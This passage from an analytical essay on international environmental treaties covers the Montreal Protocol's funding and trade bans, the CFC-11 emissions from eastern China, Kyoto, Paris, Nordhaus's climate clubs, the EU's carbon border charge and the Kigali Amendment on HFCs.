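Within China, the trade threat directly affected refrigerator makers because they sold abroad. Foam makers sold mostly at home, so the Fund's money was most of their motive to change. The payments also removed the objections of the ministries that represented CFC makers. But without the trade threat, the Ministry of Light Industry would have had a much weaker case for joining, and China might have held out for more money.

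Chinese officials also had reasons besides money to join. Xiaoyan Tang, a chemist at Peking University, had studied ozone depletion since 1984 and helped convince senior leaders that it mattered. The environment agency stood to gain staff and authority from running the Fund's projects. China also wanted to look like a responsible power that spoke for the developing world.

India had few such allies. Its environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and its scientists preferred to work on local pollution. Two-thirds of the businesses that used the chemicals were small or informal, and officials did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them. A vocal minority regarded the treaty as green imperialism, a way for rich countries to use the environment to control poorer ones. India had only begun to open its economy, so it probably worried less than China about losing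 exports.

India's government was still undecided after the London conference. In the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers* for August 1990, the environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the upper house of parliament that joining would cost the government nothing, because the Fund would cover the cost of switching, and that the conference had "largely accepted" India's position. But Talbot reports that outside parliament she considered the $40 million meant for India inadequate for a conversion that might cost $600 million.

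The $40 million offer was only a first instalment. By itself, it would have covered one-fifteenth of India's estimate and could hardly explain why India joined. But the amended treaty made an open-ended promise that the Fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs", and closing India's CFC plants alone later brought in twice the first instalment. The promise depended on donors' willingness to renew it, which gave a cautious government a reason to wait. In the end, Pfluger argues, India saw no better way to obtain the aid and avoid the sanctions.

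The same combination of funding and trade pressure was present ten years later. China had not accepted the treaty's 1992 amendment, largely because its farmers and tobacco growers relied on methyl bromide. It wanted the Fund's help to test alternatives before committing, but it could not get more than preliminary funding until it ratified. A ban on trading HCFCs with countries that had not accepted the amendment was due at the start of 2004. India accepted the amendment on 3 March 2003 and China on 22 April. It isn't possible to say whether the funding condition or the trade ban mattered more.

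### What the money bought

The Fund started slowly because donors paid late. They owed $53.3 million for 1991, and by June of that year the Fund had received $12.7 million. At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the Malaysian delegate, who was in the chair, complained that many countries had not paid. The Executive Committee's chairman warned that the committee's work would stop without more money, and suggested that governments that did not intend to pay should admit it. The scale of contributions was supposed to prevent donors from free-riding, but it only set what each government owed, and nobody could force a government to pay.

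By then the Committee had approved 60 projects to eliminate more than 30,000 tonnes of the chemicals, about a fifth of what the treaty's developing countries consumed, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). Most of the first national programmes aimed to phase out the chemicals on the industrial countries' timetable, ten years earlier than the treaty required. The parties elected India's environment minister president of that meeting, five months after India joined the treaty.

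Another shortfall, of nearly $10 million, held up eligible projects in December 1994. Some experts believed that industrial countries had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. But the Fund had disbursed about $900 million by the time developing countries' CFC limits began in 1999, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. Donors had pledged $2.7 billion by 2010.

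China's use of the chemicals had kept growing. Its share of world consumption reached 30% in 1997, partly because industrial countries had stopped. But it met the 1999 freeze on CFCs, and total production then fell year by year under the closure agreement. India's complaint that rich countries paid too little is fair if judged by India's own estimate of the cost. But governments had good reason to state high costs before a negotiation, and the phase-out turned out cheaper than experts had predicted. In 1992 the head of the treaty's assessment panels reported that cost estimates had fallen well below those of 1989.

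### CFC-11 in the air after 2012

Developing countries had to stop making CFCs by 2010 and had reported almost no production since 2006. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of CFC-11 had nevertheless risen. Emissions should have fallen as old foam and refrigerators slowly leaked the CFC-11 they still held.

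The evidence of extra emissions came from air sampled at remote stations around the world. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate of about 2% a year, so scientists can calculate how far its concentration would fall without new emissions. The difference between that and the measured fall gives the year's emissions. The concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast. In a simple model, the slowdown was explained by an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year, an increase of about 25%.

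Slower mixing between the upper and lower atmosphere could have produced part of the same effect, and the team's more detailed models suggested the true rise might be as little as half as large. Two other measurements pointed to a real source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as it would if someone in the north was releasing more CFC-11. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, peaks in CFC-11 began to coincide with peaks in other industrial gases, in a pattern that suggested the emissions came from eastern Asia.

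*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues, then located much of the source. It used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind often arrives from the Chinese mainland. CFC-11 readings there spike when the air has passed over a source. Weather models trace the path the air took before each spike, and several years of spikes together produce a map of emissions. Eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The stations covered too little of the world to locate the rest.

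Leaks from old foam could not plausibly have risen so much so suddenly, so the team concluded that someone had probably resumed production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that eighteen foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11. They preferred it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which the treaty was by then restricting as well. Foam traps most of the gas used to blow it, so illegal production must have been considerably larger than the emissions.

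This was a limited failure of the bargain the Fund had paid for. China had closed the plants on the Fund's list, and auditors had checked them. But the auditors had no reason to visit undeclared workshops, and CFC-11 is simple enough for a small workshop to make. Paying to close a plant does not remove the profit from opening another, particularly when a later rule makes the substitute more expensive.

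In November 2018, the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops and tightened monitoring of companies that produce carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Measurements published in 2021 showed that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019, and that global emissions had dropped sharply too. Exposing the emissions was enough to restore compliance, and the parties never had to cut off China's trade or funding.

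Detection depended partly on geography, because two sensitive stations happened to lie downwind of the source. Large parts of the developing world have no such stations, so a similar workshop there might go unnoticed for much longer. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments discussed adding stations in underrepresented regions but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

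### The replenishment of 2026

Donors renew the Fund every three years. At the Kigali meeting they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier periods. The treaty's experts had estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The agreed sum covers 41% to 56% of that estimate, and the new money alone covers 21% to 29%.

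Much of the estimate is for work that did not exist when China and India joined, because the Fund now also pays for national plans to cut HFCs. The unspent $335 million suggests that donations have not been the only constraint and that some countries have been slow to carry out approved projects. The Secretariat describes the package as adequate, but Rwanda's environment minister had told the meeting that resources had to come first "because everything else depends on them". Under the amended Article 5, a developing country can still cite a lack of funding as a reason for missing a limit. The experts also expect needs of $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032, not counting any work that the smaller budget postpones.

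## The Kyoto Protocol and later attempts to penalise outsiders

After Montreal, many people expected governments to deal with climate change just as quickly. In 1988 a conference in Toronto recommended that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Barrett points out that by 2004 emissions had risen by 32%. Climate negotiators copied the ozone treaty's national limits and deadlines but not its trade restrictions, and competitiveness concerns hindered the negotiations from the start.

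The European Community ran into competitiveness concerns first. In the early 1990s the European Commission proposed a carbon tax equivalent to $3 a barrel of oil, rising to $10, which would probably have held the Community's emissions at their 1990 level. In May 1992 the Community exempted the most energy-intensive industries so that foreign competitors would not gain an advantage. It also made the tax conditional on other rich countries, especially the United States and Japan, adopting the same one. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, put the chances of that at nil, and the Community dropped the tax. In June 1992, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed a climate convention that set no binding limits.

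### The Senate's two conditions

In 1995 the convention's members agreed that industrial countries would accept limits first. The US Senate objected. In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations in Kyoto, it voted 95–0 for a resolution written by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution asked President Clinton not to sign a climate agreement unless developing countries accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period as the United States and the agreement would not seriously harm the American economy. Byrd said that by serious harm the Senate meant "capital flight and a loss of jobs in the United States". The resolution did not bind Clinton, but no treaty can bind the United States without the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

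As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the condition on developing countries would have ruled out the Montreal Protocol, which gave them a ten-year delay. Yet the Senate approved that treaty unanimously in 1988, when senators had better reasons to accept a delay. The treaty capped developing countries' consumption during the delay and barred them from exporting CFCs to countries outside it, so American producers had less to fear from factories moving abroad. Those producers also wanted the treaty. Kyoto had no such protections and set no date for developing countries to accept limits.

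Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. The United States was to cut by 7%, the European Union by 8% and Japan by 6%. Countries could buy and sell parts of their allowances. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but said it would not send it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the treaty on the two grounds the Senate had raised in its July 1997 resolution, writing that it exempted "80% of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy.

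The American exit weakened the treaty for the countries that stayed. Canada and Japan worried that their industries would lose business to countries without limits, so they insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify.

### Kyoto and the four levers

The United States, the European Union, Russia and Japan together produced 86% of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, but each had to change the behaviour of millions of people and firms, because carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel in power stations, cars, boilers and factories. No company was in DuPont's position, either. DuPont could sell its customers a more expensive coolant, but coal producers, like the makers of methyl bromide, had no substitute to sell.

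Estimates of the cost of replacing fossil fuels varied widely. In one early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add 4 to 6 cents to a gallon of petrol and $70–110 a year to a family's energy bills. The Department of Energy expected petrol to rise from $1.39 to as much as $1.91 a gallon and electricity prices to rise by 20–86%. An industry-funded study estimated that the protocol would cost $2,700 a year per household and eliminate 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein thinks the industry figures were wildly inflated, but they received a lot of publicity.

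Kyoto also gave companies little reason to develop cheaper alternatives. Its limits lasted five years, whereas a coal-fired power station lasts 40 or 50. A firm deciding in 2000 what to build could not know whether any limit would exist after 2012. The Montreal Protocol's cuts were permanent, so an inventor could count on a market for substitutes.

Substitutes have become cheaper since then, mainly because of national subsidies and large-scale manufacturing. Electricity from new solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. A government can now replace much of its coal power at little or no extra cost, whatever other governments do. Clean steel, cement and fertiliser still cost considerably more than the ordinary kind, and firms trade steel and fertiliser across borders in large quantities. Competitiveness concerns therefore matter most today in a few heavy industries.

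The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions, and its penalties for breaking an emissions limit were weak and never became legally binding. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in 2008–2012 had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could hold out for one that was 130 tonnes looser. It could also miss the next limit and postpone the extra cuts again. Other members could suspend a country's right to trade allowances, but excluding a large seller would raise prices for buyers, and excluding a large buyer would hurt sellers.

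Canada's conduct shows how little the penalties mattered. It had promised to cut its emissions by 6%, but by 2005 they were about 30 percentage points above that target. The government gave up on the target and announced in December 2011 that Canada would leave the treaty, which it did a year later. Canadian exporters lost no sales as a result, and their largest customer, the United States, was outside the treaty too.

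Barrett's figures show how loosely the limits matched the effort countries had to make.

| Country | Kyoto limit, compared with base year | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | +16% |
| Canada | −6% | +25% |
| Japan | −6% | +7% |
| Spain | +15% | +53% |
| Germany | −21% | −18% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −15% |
| Russia | 0% | −29% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −55% |

Russian and Ukrainian emissions fell because their economies collapsed after 1990, and German emissions fell partly because East German industry collapsed. Russia could sell the difference between its limit and its emissions, which critics called "hot air". In effect this was a side payment that gave Russia a strong reason to join, and it helped to save the treaty. Kyoto could take effect only if the countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. The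 United States had produced 36% and Russia 17.5%, so once the United States left, the rest could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified, and the treaty took effect in 2005. But every allowance that Russia sold let another country emit more, without any new cut in Russia.

All the countries that remained bound by their Kyoto limits formally met them for 2008–2012. The recession after 2008 helped, and several countries bought credits to cover emissions above their limits.

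Developing countries received money mainly through the Clean Development Mechanism, which let a firm in a rich country pay for a project in a poor one, such as a wind farm, and count the avoided emissions towards its own limit. Barrett objects that approving projects one by one was expensive and that the total was too small to change how a country developed. Much of the early money went to a few factories that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making coolant. The mechanism also discouraged developing countries from accepting limits. It paid for cuts in countries that had no limits, so a government that accepted one would have had to make some of those cuts itself and would have lost the income from selling them. The Multilateral Fund instead paid developing countries that had accepted limits.

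### One treaty for every gas and sector

Kyoto put all six gases and most sectors of the economy under a single limit for each country. Economists liked this because a country could make its cheapest cuts first, whether in power stations, farming or chemical plants. Barrett argues that the single limit made the whole treaty as hard to enforce as its hardest part.

Trade restrictions could enforce an emissions limit on aluminium smelters but not on power stations. If smelters in one country face a limit and those in another do not, production moves to the second. Members of an aluminium treaty would therefore gain by refusing to buy aluminium from outsiders, so their threat to do so would be credible. Electricity rarely crosses borders, so members could not enforce a limit on power stations this way. Under a single national limit, a country might break its promise because of its power stations,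 cars or farms. Its partners would then have to punish its whole economy, at a high cost to themselves, and everyone knows they probably wouldn't.

Barrett's alternative is a set of separate agreements, each with its own enforcement. Aluminium is the best candidate because it resembles CFCs in 1987. When Barrett wrote in 2008, twelve countries made 82% of the world's supply and ten companies made more than half. The industry used only two smelting technologies, and remelting scrap releases 95% less greenhouse gas than making new metal. An aluminium treaty could pay poorer producers to meet a common standard and then ban imports from countries that stayed out. Barrett also suggested a separate treaty for the three industrial gases on the Kyoto list, including HFCs. The ozone treaty already treated each group of chemicals separately.

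Splitting up the problem would make the same total reduction cost more, because a country could no longer replace expensive cuts in steel with cheap ones in farming. It also leaves electricity, the largest source of emissions, until last. There, Barrett would rely on domestic policy, comparison between countries and joint research into new ways of generating power. That looked like a serious gap in 2008, although cheap solar power has since made it smaller.

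### Sunstein's comparison of the two treaties

Sunstein thinks the treaties' designs mattered less than what the United States expected to gain from them. The American government expected large benefits at a small cost from Montreal, and small benefits at a large cost from Kyoto. Sunstein supports this with estimates from several sources, given in billions of 1985 dollars for the American Montreal figures and billions of 1990 dollars for all the Kyoto figures.

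| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, for the US | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, for the US if it acted alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, for the US | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, for the US if it acted alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Montreal, for the world | 1,131 | 235 | about 900 |
| Kyoto, for the world | 96 | 217 to 338 | about −120 to −242 |

This account explains why several governments changed sides. Britain resisted controls on CFCs, which the British company ICI exported, but supported limits on greenhouse gases. By 1997 Britain's emissions were 5% below the 1990 level, and Germany's were 10% below. American emissions were rising, so the United States would have borne by far the largest cost.

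In the table, Montreal's benefit to the United States is three times its benefit to the whole world, which includes the United States, because the two estimates rest on different assumptions. The American estimate, from the EPA, runs to 2165, counts more than five million avoided deaths from skin cancer and uses a low discount rate, the rate at which an estimate shrinks future gains. The world estimate builds on a Canadian study, stops in 2060 and counts 333,500 avoided deaths. The treaty's benefits were 170 times its costs by the EPA's figures and about five times by the other estimate. Even if the United States had acted alone, the policy would have lost money only if the EPA had overstated the benefits more than 65-fold.

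The Kyoto figures come mostly from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, which is why its benefits look so small. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a dollar of benefit a century from now is worth 2 cents today. At 2% it is worth 14 cents, so using the lower rate could multiply the $12 billion benefit by up to seven, to $84 billion, which is still far below the $325 billion cost. The cost estimate matters more. It assumes that industrial countries trade allowances only with each other. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost at $852 billion without any trading and at $91 billion with trading among all countries. With worldwide trading and the lower discount rate, the United States would have come close to breaking even.

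Sunstein is therefore probably right that Kyoto as written was a bad bargain for the United States, but much of the reason was the treaty's design. The benefits were small because developing countries had no limits and the limits on other countries were modest and short-lived. The Montreal estimates, by contrast, assume that other countries joined and complied, which they did partly because of the trade bans and the Fund. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the treaty. American self-interest explains why the United States pushed for a treaty, but not why enough other countries joined to make it work.

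The Senate also could not have seen these numbers when it voted in July 1997, because Kyoto's terms did not yet exist and Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000. Sunstein accepts that few senators read cost-benefit studies but argues that they had a rough sense of the result. The resolution fits that view, but it fits the competitiveness concern at least as well, since it lists job losses and trade disadvantages. The exemption for developing countries made both problems worse by reducing what the United States would gain from the treaty and giving American firms a reason to move.

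### The Paris Agreement

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments largely gave up on binding limits. Every country, rich or poor, submits a national plan with a target it chooses itself, and faces no penalty for missing it. This mostly meets the Senate's two conditions. Developing countries make commitments in the same period as rich ones, and the United States can avoid economic harm by choosing an easy target.

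The United States still withdrew from the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and withdrew again on 27 January 2026. When President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he complained that the agreement let China and India expand coal power while it held back American industry. This was the same competitiveness concern as in 1997, but the agreement did not require the United States to do anything its government had not chosen. Party politics explains the exits better than cost does, since Democratic presidents joined twice and a Republican president left twice. In 1997 the Senate had been unanimous in opposing a climate treaty without limits for developing countries. A treaty designed to satisfy competitiveness concerns may therefore still lose a country whose political parties disagree about the problem it addresses.

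Almost every other country has stayed in the Paris Agreement. A draft of the main decision at the November 2026 climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counts 167 parties with new national plans. It projects warming of around 2.6°C if they all carry out their plans in full, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to Paris, since cheaper clean energy would have reduced emissions anyway. The draft also projects that warming will exceed 1.5°C, the limit governments had hoped to keep to, within the next few years.

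Payments are much harder to use as a lever for climate than for ozone. According to the draft, developing countries estimate that their climate plans will cost $455–584 billion a year until 2030. The ozone treaty's experts put developing countries' needs for 2027–2029 at $410–564 million a year, about a thousandth as much. Rich countries could fund the ozone phase-out almost unnoticed, but they can't do that for an energy system.

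### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus, whose figures Sunstein used against Kyoto, later proposed a way to add trade penalties. *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, for example $25 a tonne, which each member can apply through a tax or tradable permits. Members then charge the same small tariff on all goods from countries outside the club. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon a product contains, so customs officers don't need to measure it. Barrett had similarly argued in 2008 that a trade measure meant to stop free riding can be blunt because its purpose is to coerce.

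Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club held together, which agrees with Barrett's earlier models. At a price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even the highest tariff left many regions outside.

A hypothetical country shows why the carbon price matters so much. It sells $500 billion of goods a year to club members and would cut its emissions by half a billion tonnes for every $25 added to the carbon price.

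| Carbon price | Emissions cut (billion tonnes) | Yearly cost of joining | Tariff that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.5 | $6 billion | about 1% |
| $50 | 1.0 | $25 billion | 5% |
| $100 | 2.0 | $100 billion | 20% |

Doubling the carbon price doubles both the tonnes a country cuts and the average cost of each tonne, so the cost of joining quadruples. The tariff on non-members has to rise just as quickly. A club can therefore recruit members easily for a modest policy but only with great difficulty for an ambitious one. Treaties without penalties face the same trade-off at a lower level of effort.

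A tariff of a few per cent is also a more credible threat than an embargo, because it costs the countries that impose it little and can even benefit them by lowering foreign sellers' prices. But the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and in practice they would. When the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. World trade rules permitted the European tariffs because the American ones had broken those rules. A club's uniform tariff would very likely break them too, and Nordhaus acknowledged that governments would have to change trade law first.

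Nobody has tried the proposal in full. The G7 governments set up a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no tariff on outsiders.

### The EU's border charge

The European Union has instead adopted the kind of measure Nordhaus wanted to avoid. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges for imports according to the emissions from making each product. It covers iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions, but imports since January 2026 have incurred the charge.

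Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To protect heavy industry from foreign competitors, it gave those factories most of their permits free. It is now withdrawing the free permits in stages until 2034 and raising a charge on imports at the same pace. Importers buy certificates for the emissions from making their goods, minus a deduction for the permits a European factory would still receive free. The European Commission makes this deduction to avoid favouring European goods over imports. Importers can also subtract any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM benchmarks show high costs on defaults*.

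The consultancy guide GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* calculates the certificates an importer owes for a tonne of hot-rolled steel from India. If the mill has no verified figures, the importer uses a default value of 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and adds a 10% mark-up, for a total of 4.708 tonnes. The importer then deducts 1.336 tonnes for free permits, which is a benchmark of 1.37 tonnes multiplied by 0.975, because the EU still hands out 97.5% of the free permits in 2026. That leaves 3.372 tonnes to cover with certificates.

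The Commission sets the certificate price for each quarter of 2026 from the average price at its permit auctions. For the second quarter it was €75.28, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026). Certificates for steel imported that quarter on the default values cost 3.372 × €75.28, or about €254 a tonne. Without the deduction, which ends in 2034, they would cost €354 a tonne at the same price and emissions.

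Default values, like the averages in the American tax on CFCs, let officials charge for emissions they cannot observe. The EU sets its defaults high, so a clean producer has a reason to pay for an inspection. IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) estimates that the defaults add €87–150 to a tonne of flat-rolled steel from Vietnam, equal to a tariff of 12–22%, and that verified figures would usually lower the charge considerably.

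That charge is heavy, but it falls on a small part of Vietnam's trade. The scheme covers only 0.7% of the country's exports, so even if exporters paid 12–22% on all of these goods, the total would be 0.08–0.15% of Vietnam's export earnings. A uniform 3% tariff on everything Vietnam sells to Europe would cost it far more and would give its government a reason to change national policy. The border charge mainly gives steelmakers a reason to measure and reduce their own emissions.

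China's position is similar. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, published by the think tank Sandbag, Neder (2026) calculates that China sold the EU 11.2 million tonnes of the covered goods in 2025. If those goods were as carbon-intensive as the Chinese average, the yearly charge would reach €1.385 billion by 2034. Chinese sellers would recover part of this because European prices will rise as European producers lose their free permits, leaving a net cost of €935 million.

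Chinese steelmakers could also avoid most of the EU's carbon border charge by sending Europe their cleanest steel and selling the rest elsewhere. The covered exports are only 0.8% of China's flat steel output, and Neder estimates that one modern plant using half scrap could almost supply them. If Chinese firms reserved their lowest-carbon products for Europe, the charge would fall to €303 million and they would make a net gain of €147 million. Emissions would fall very little, because the same Chinese mills would still be running. Neder adds that the EU is gradually closing some of these loopholes.

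Trading partners have reacted with hostility. According to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU is imposing its own carbon price on poorer countries without their agreement. The dispute made trade a central subject at the climate conference in Brazil in November 2025 and led to calls for talks on such measures. Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, reports that small Indian steel exporters face compliance costs and weaker European demand. The objection is reasonable, because the Montreal trade bans came with a fund for poor countries, whereas the border charge was not part of any bargain with the countries that pay it.

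Governments can respond in a way that helps the climate by pricing carbon themselves. If India did this for its steelmakers, it would keep money that otherwise goes to the EU. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it may have had other motives. Neder expects this to earn Chinese firms only very small discounts at the European border, because they receive most of their permits free.

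The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge as a tool to prevent carbon leakage and promote decarbonisation worldwide. The Climate Leadership Council's *A Guide to the EU CBAM* (2026) also notes that the EU wants it to bring about emissions cuts in countries that export to Europe. A comparison with Nordhaus's club and with Article 4, the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders, shows that the charge is better suited to preventing leakage than to bringing about cuts abroad.

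| | Article 4 | Nordhaus's club | EU border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | All parties to the treaty | All club members | The EU |
| What it does | Bans trade in the chemicals and some goods containing them | Adds the same tariff to all imports | Charges for the emissions behind a few kinds of goods |
| Who pays | Countries outside the treaty | Countries outside the club | Importers of goods from almost anywhere |
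| How to avoid it | Join, or meet the treaty's limits | Join and price carbon | Make cleaner goods, or pay for carbon at home |

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol penalised governments for staying out, whereas the EU charge depends on a producer's emissions, whichever agreements its government has joined. An American mill with low emissions pays little even though the United States has left the Paris Agreement, and an Indian mill with high emissions pays a lot even though India is a member. The nearest equivalent to joining is to take part in the EU's permit market, as Norway does, or to link a national market to it, as Switzerland has done. Goods from both countries are exempt.

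Article 4 also grew stronger as more countries joined. By contrast, the EU is currently the only large market with a charge of this kind, so a steelmaker with high emissions can still sell almost everywhere else. If several large economies adopted similar charges, producers would find it much harder to send clean steel to one market and dirty steel to the others.

On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge from 2028 to 417 more goods that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Without that extension, a foreign firm could turn its steel into simple parts and ship those to Europe without paying. The ozone parties had closed the same gap with their list of banned products. The agreement also sets out how the EU can suspend the charge in "serious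 and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm its market. That will reassure European manufacturers who buy imported steel, but it also gives foreign governments reason to hope that they could get the charge suspended by putting enough pressure on European prices.

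## The Kigali Amendment: the ozone levers applied to a climate gas

Governments have used the ozone treaty's tools on one group of greenhouse gases, the HFCs that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12, warms the climate as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By 2016 world consumption of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year. On 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended the treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase HFCs down. The Kyoto Protocol had also covered HFCs, as one of its six gases, so the Kigali Amendment is the closest thing to an experiment on what the ozone treaty's tools can do for the climate.

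Without the amendment, HFC emissions would almost triple, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, according to the Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment's cuts should avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. It took effect in 2019, and 175 of the Protocol's 198 members had joined by October 2026.

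### Four timetables

The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published in 2024, limits HFCs by their warming effect instead of their weight. Each country multiplies the tonnes it uses of each HFC by that chemical's global warming potential, the tonnes of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years as one tonne of it. A common air-conditioning coolant is an equal mix of HFC-32, rated at 675, and HFC-125, rated at 3,500, so a tonne of it counts as about 2,088. A manufacturer that switches to pure HFC-32 cuts its total by two-thirds without giving up HFCs.

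| Countries | Baseline years | First limit | Later steps | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–2013 | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 2011–2013 | 95% from 2020 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
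| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2024–2026 | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

Each baseline also includes a share of the country's old allowance for HCFCs, the earlier substitutes. The share is 15% for most industrial countries and 65% for developing ones, which still had many HCFCs to replace. The hot countries got later dates because the alternatives available in 2016 worked less well in high temperatures. Most of their cut comes in a single step in 2047.

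Governments chose the developing countries' baseline years in advance, which gave those countries a reason to use more HFCs during them. An extra 100 tonnes a year in 2020–2022 raised a country's annual limit by 100 tonnes until 2028, and by 20 tonnes even after 2045.

### A distant trade ban and a modest fund

The amendment extends Article 4 to HFCs, so members must stop trading them with countries that have not ratified it. But this ban starts only on 1 January 2033, fourteen years after the first limits. The ban on importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty began a year after the original treaty took effect. The HFC ban also required 70 ratifications, which the amendment reached long ago.

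Many countries have joined the amendment without waiting for its trade ban. It had 130 members in January 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022). Saudi Arabia became the 166th to ratify in September 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Saudi Arabia joins global effort against climate change* (2025). Members have joined at a fairly steady pace, with nothing like the rush before the CFC trade bans of 1993. The threat of the ban may still have had some influence, because manufacturers plan far ahead. An industry presentation quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Businesses start push to convince Trump* put the usual design cycle for cooling equipment at 5–10 years.

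Developing countries can already get money for the HFC phase-down from the Multilateral Fund, which has put in $295.6 million, according to its *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* (2026). Of this, $174.5 million pays for the first stage of national plans in 91 countries, or about $1.9 million each. The plans cover import controls, training for technicians and customs officers, and help for manufacturers that change coolants. China alone received $150 million to close its CFC plants, so most of the expensive work probably lies ahead.

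The Fund also pays for more efficient equipment, because the electricity an air conditioner uses often causes more warming than the coolant it leaks. An inefficient replacement could therefore reduce HFC use but raise total emissions. In June 2026 the Fund approved the first projects under a $40 million scheme that makes cheap loans to businesses and other users. They repay the loans over eight years, and the Fund can then lend the money again.

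### Why American manufacturers wanted the treaty

The main new coolants are HFOs (hydrofluoroolefins), which break down in the air within weeks and so cause very little warming. Two American companies, Honeywell and Chemours (the chemicals business that DuPont spun off in 2015), hold many of the patents. HFCs had become a cheap commodity that Chinese factories made in bulk, so a worldwide limit on them would move sales from Chinese producers towards the American patent holders.

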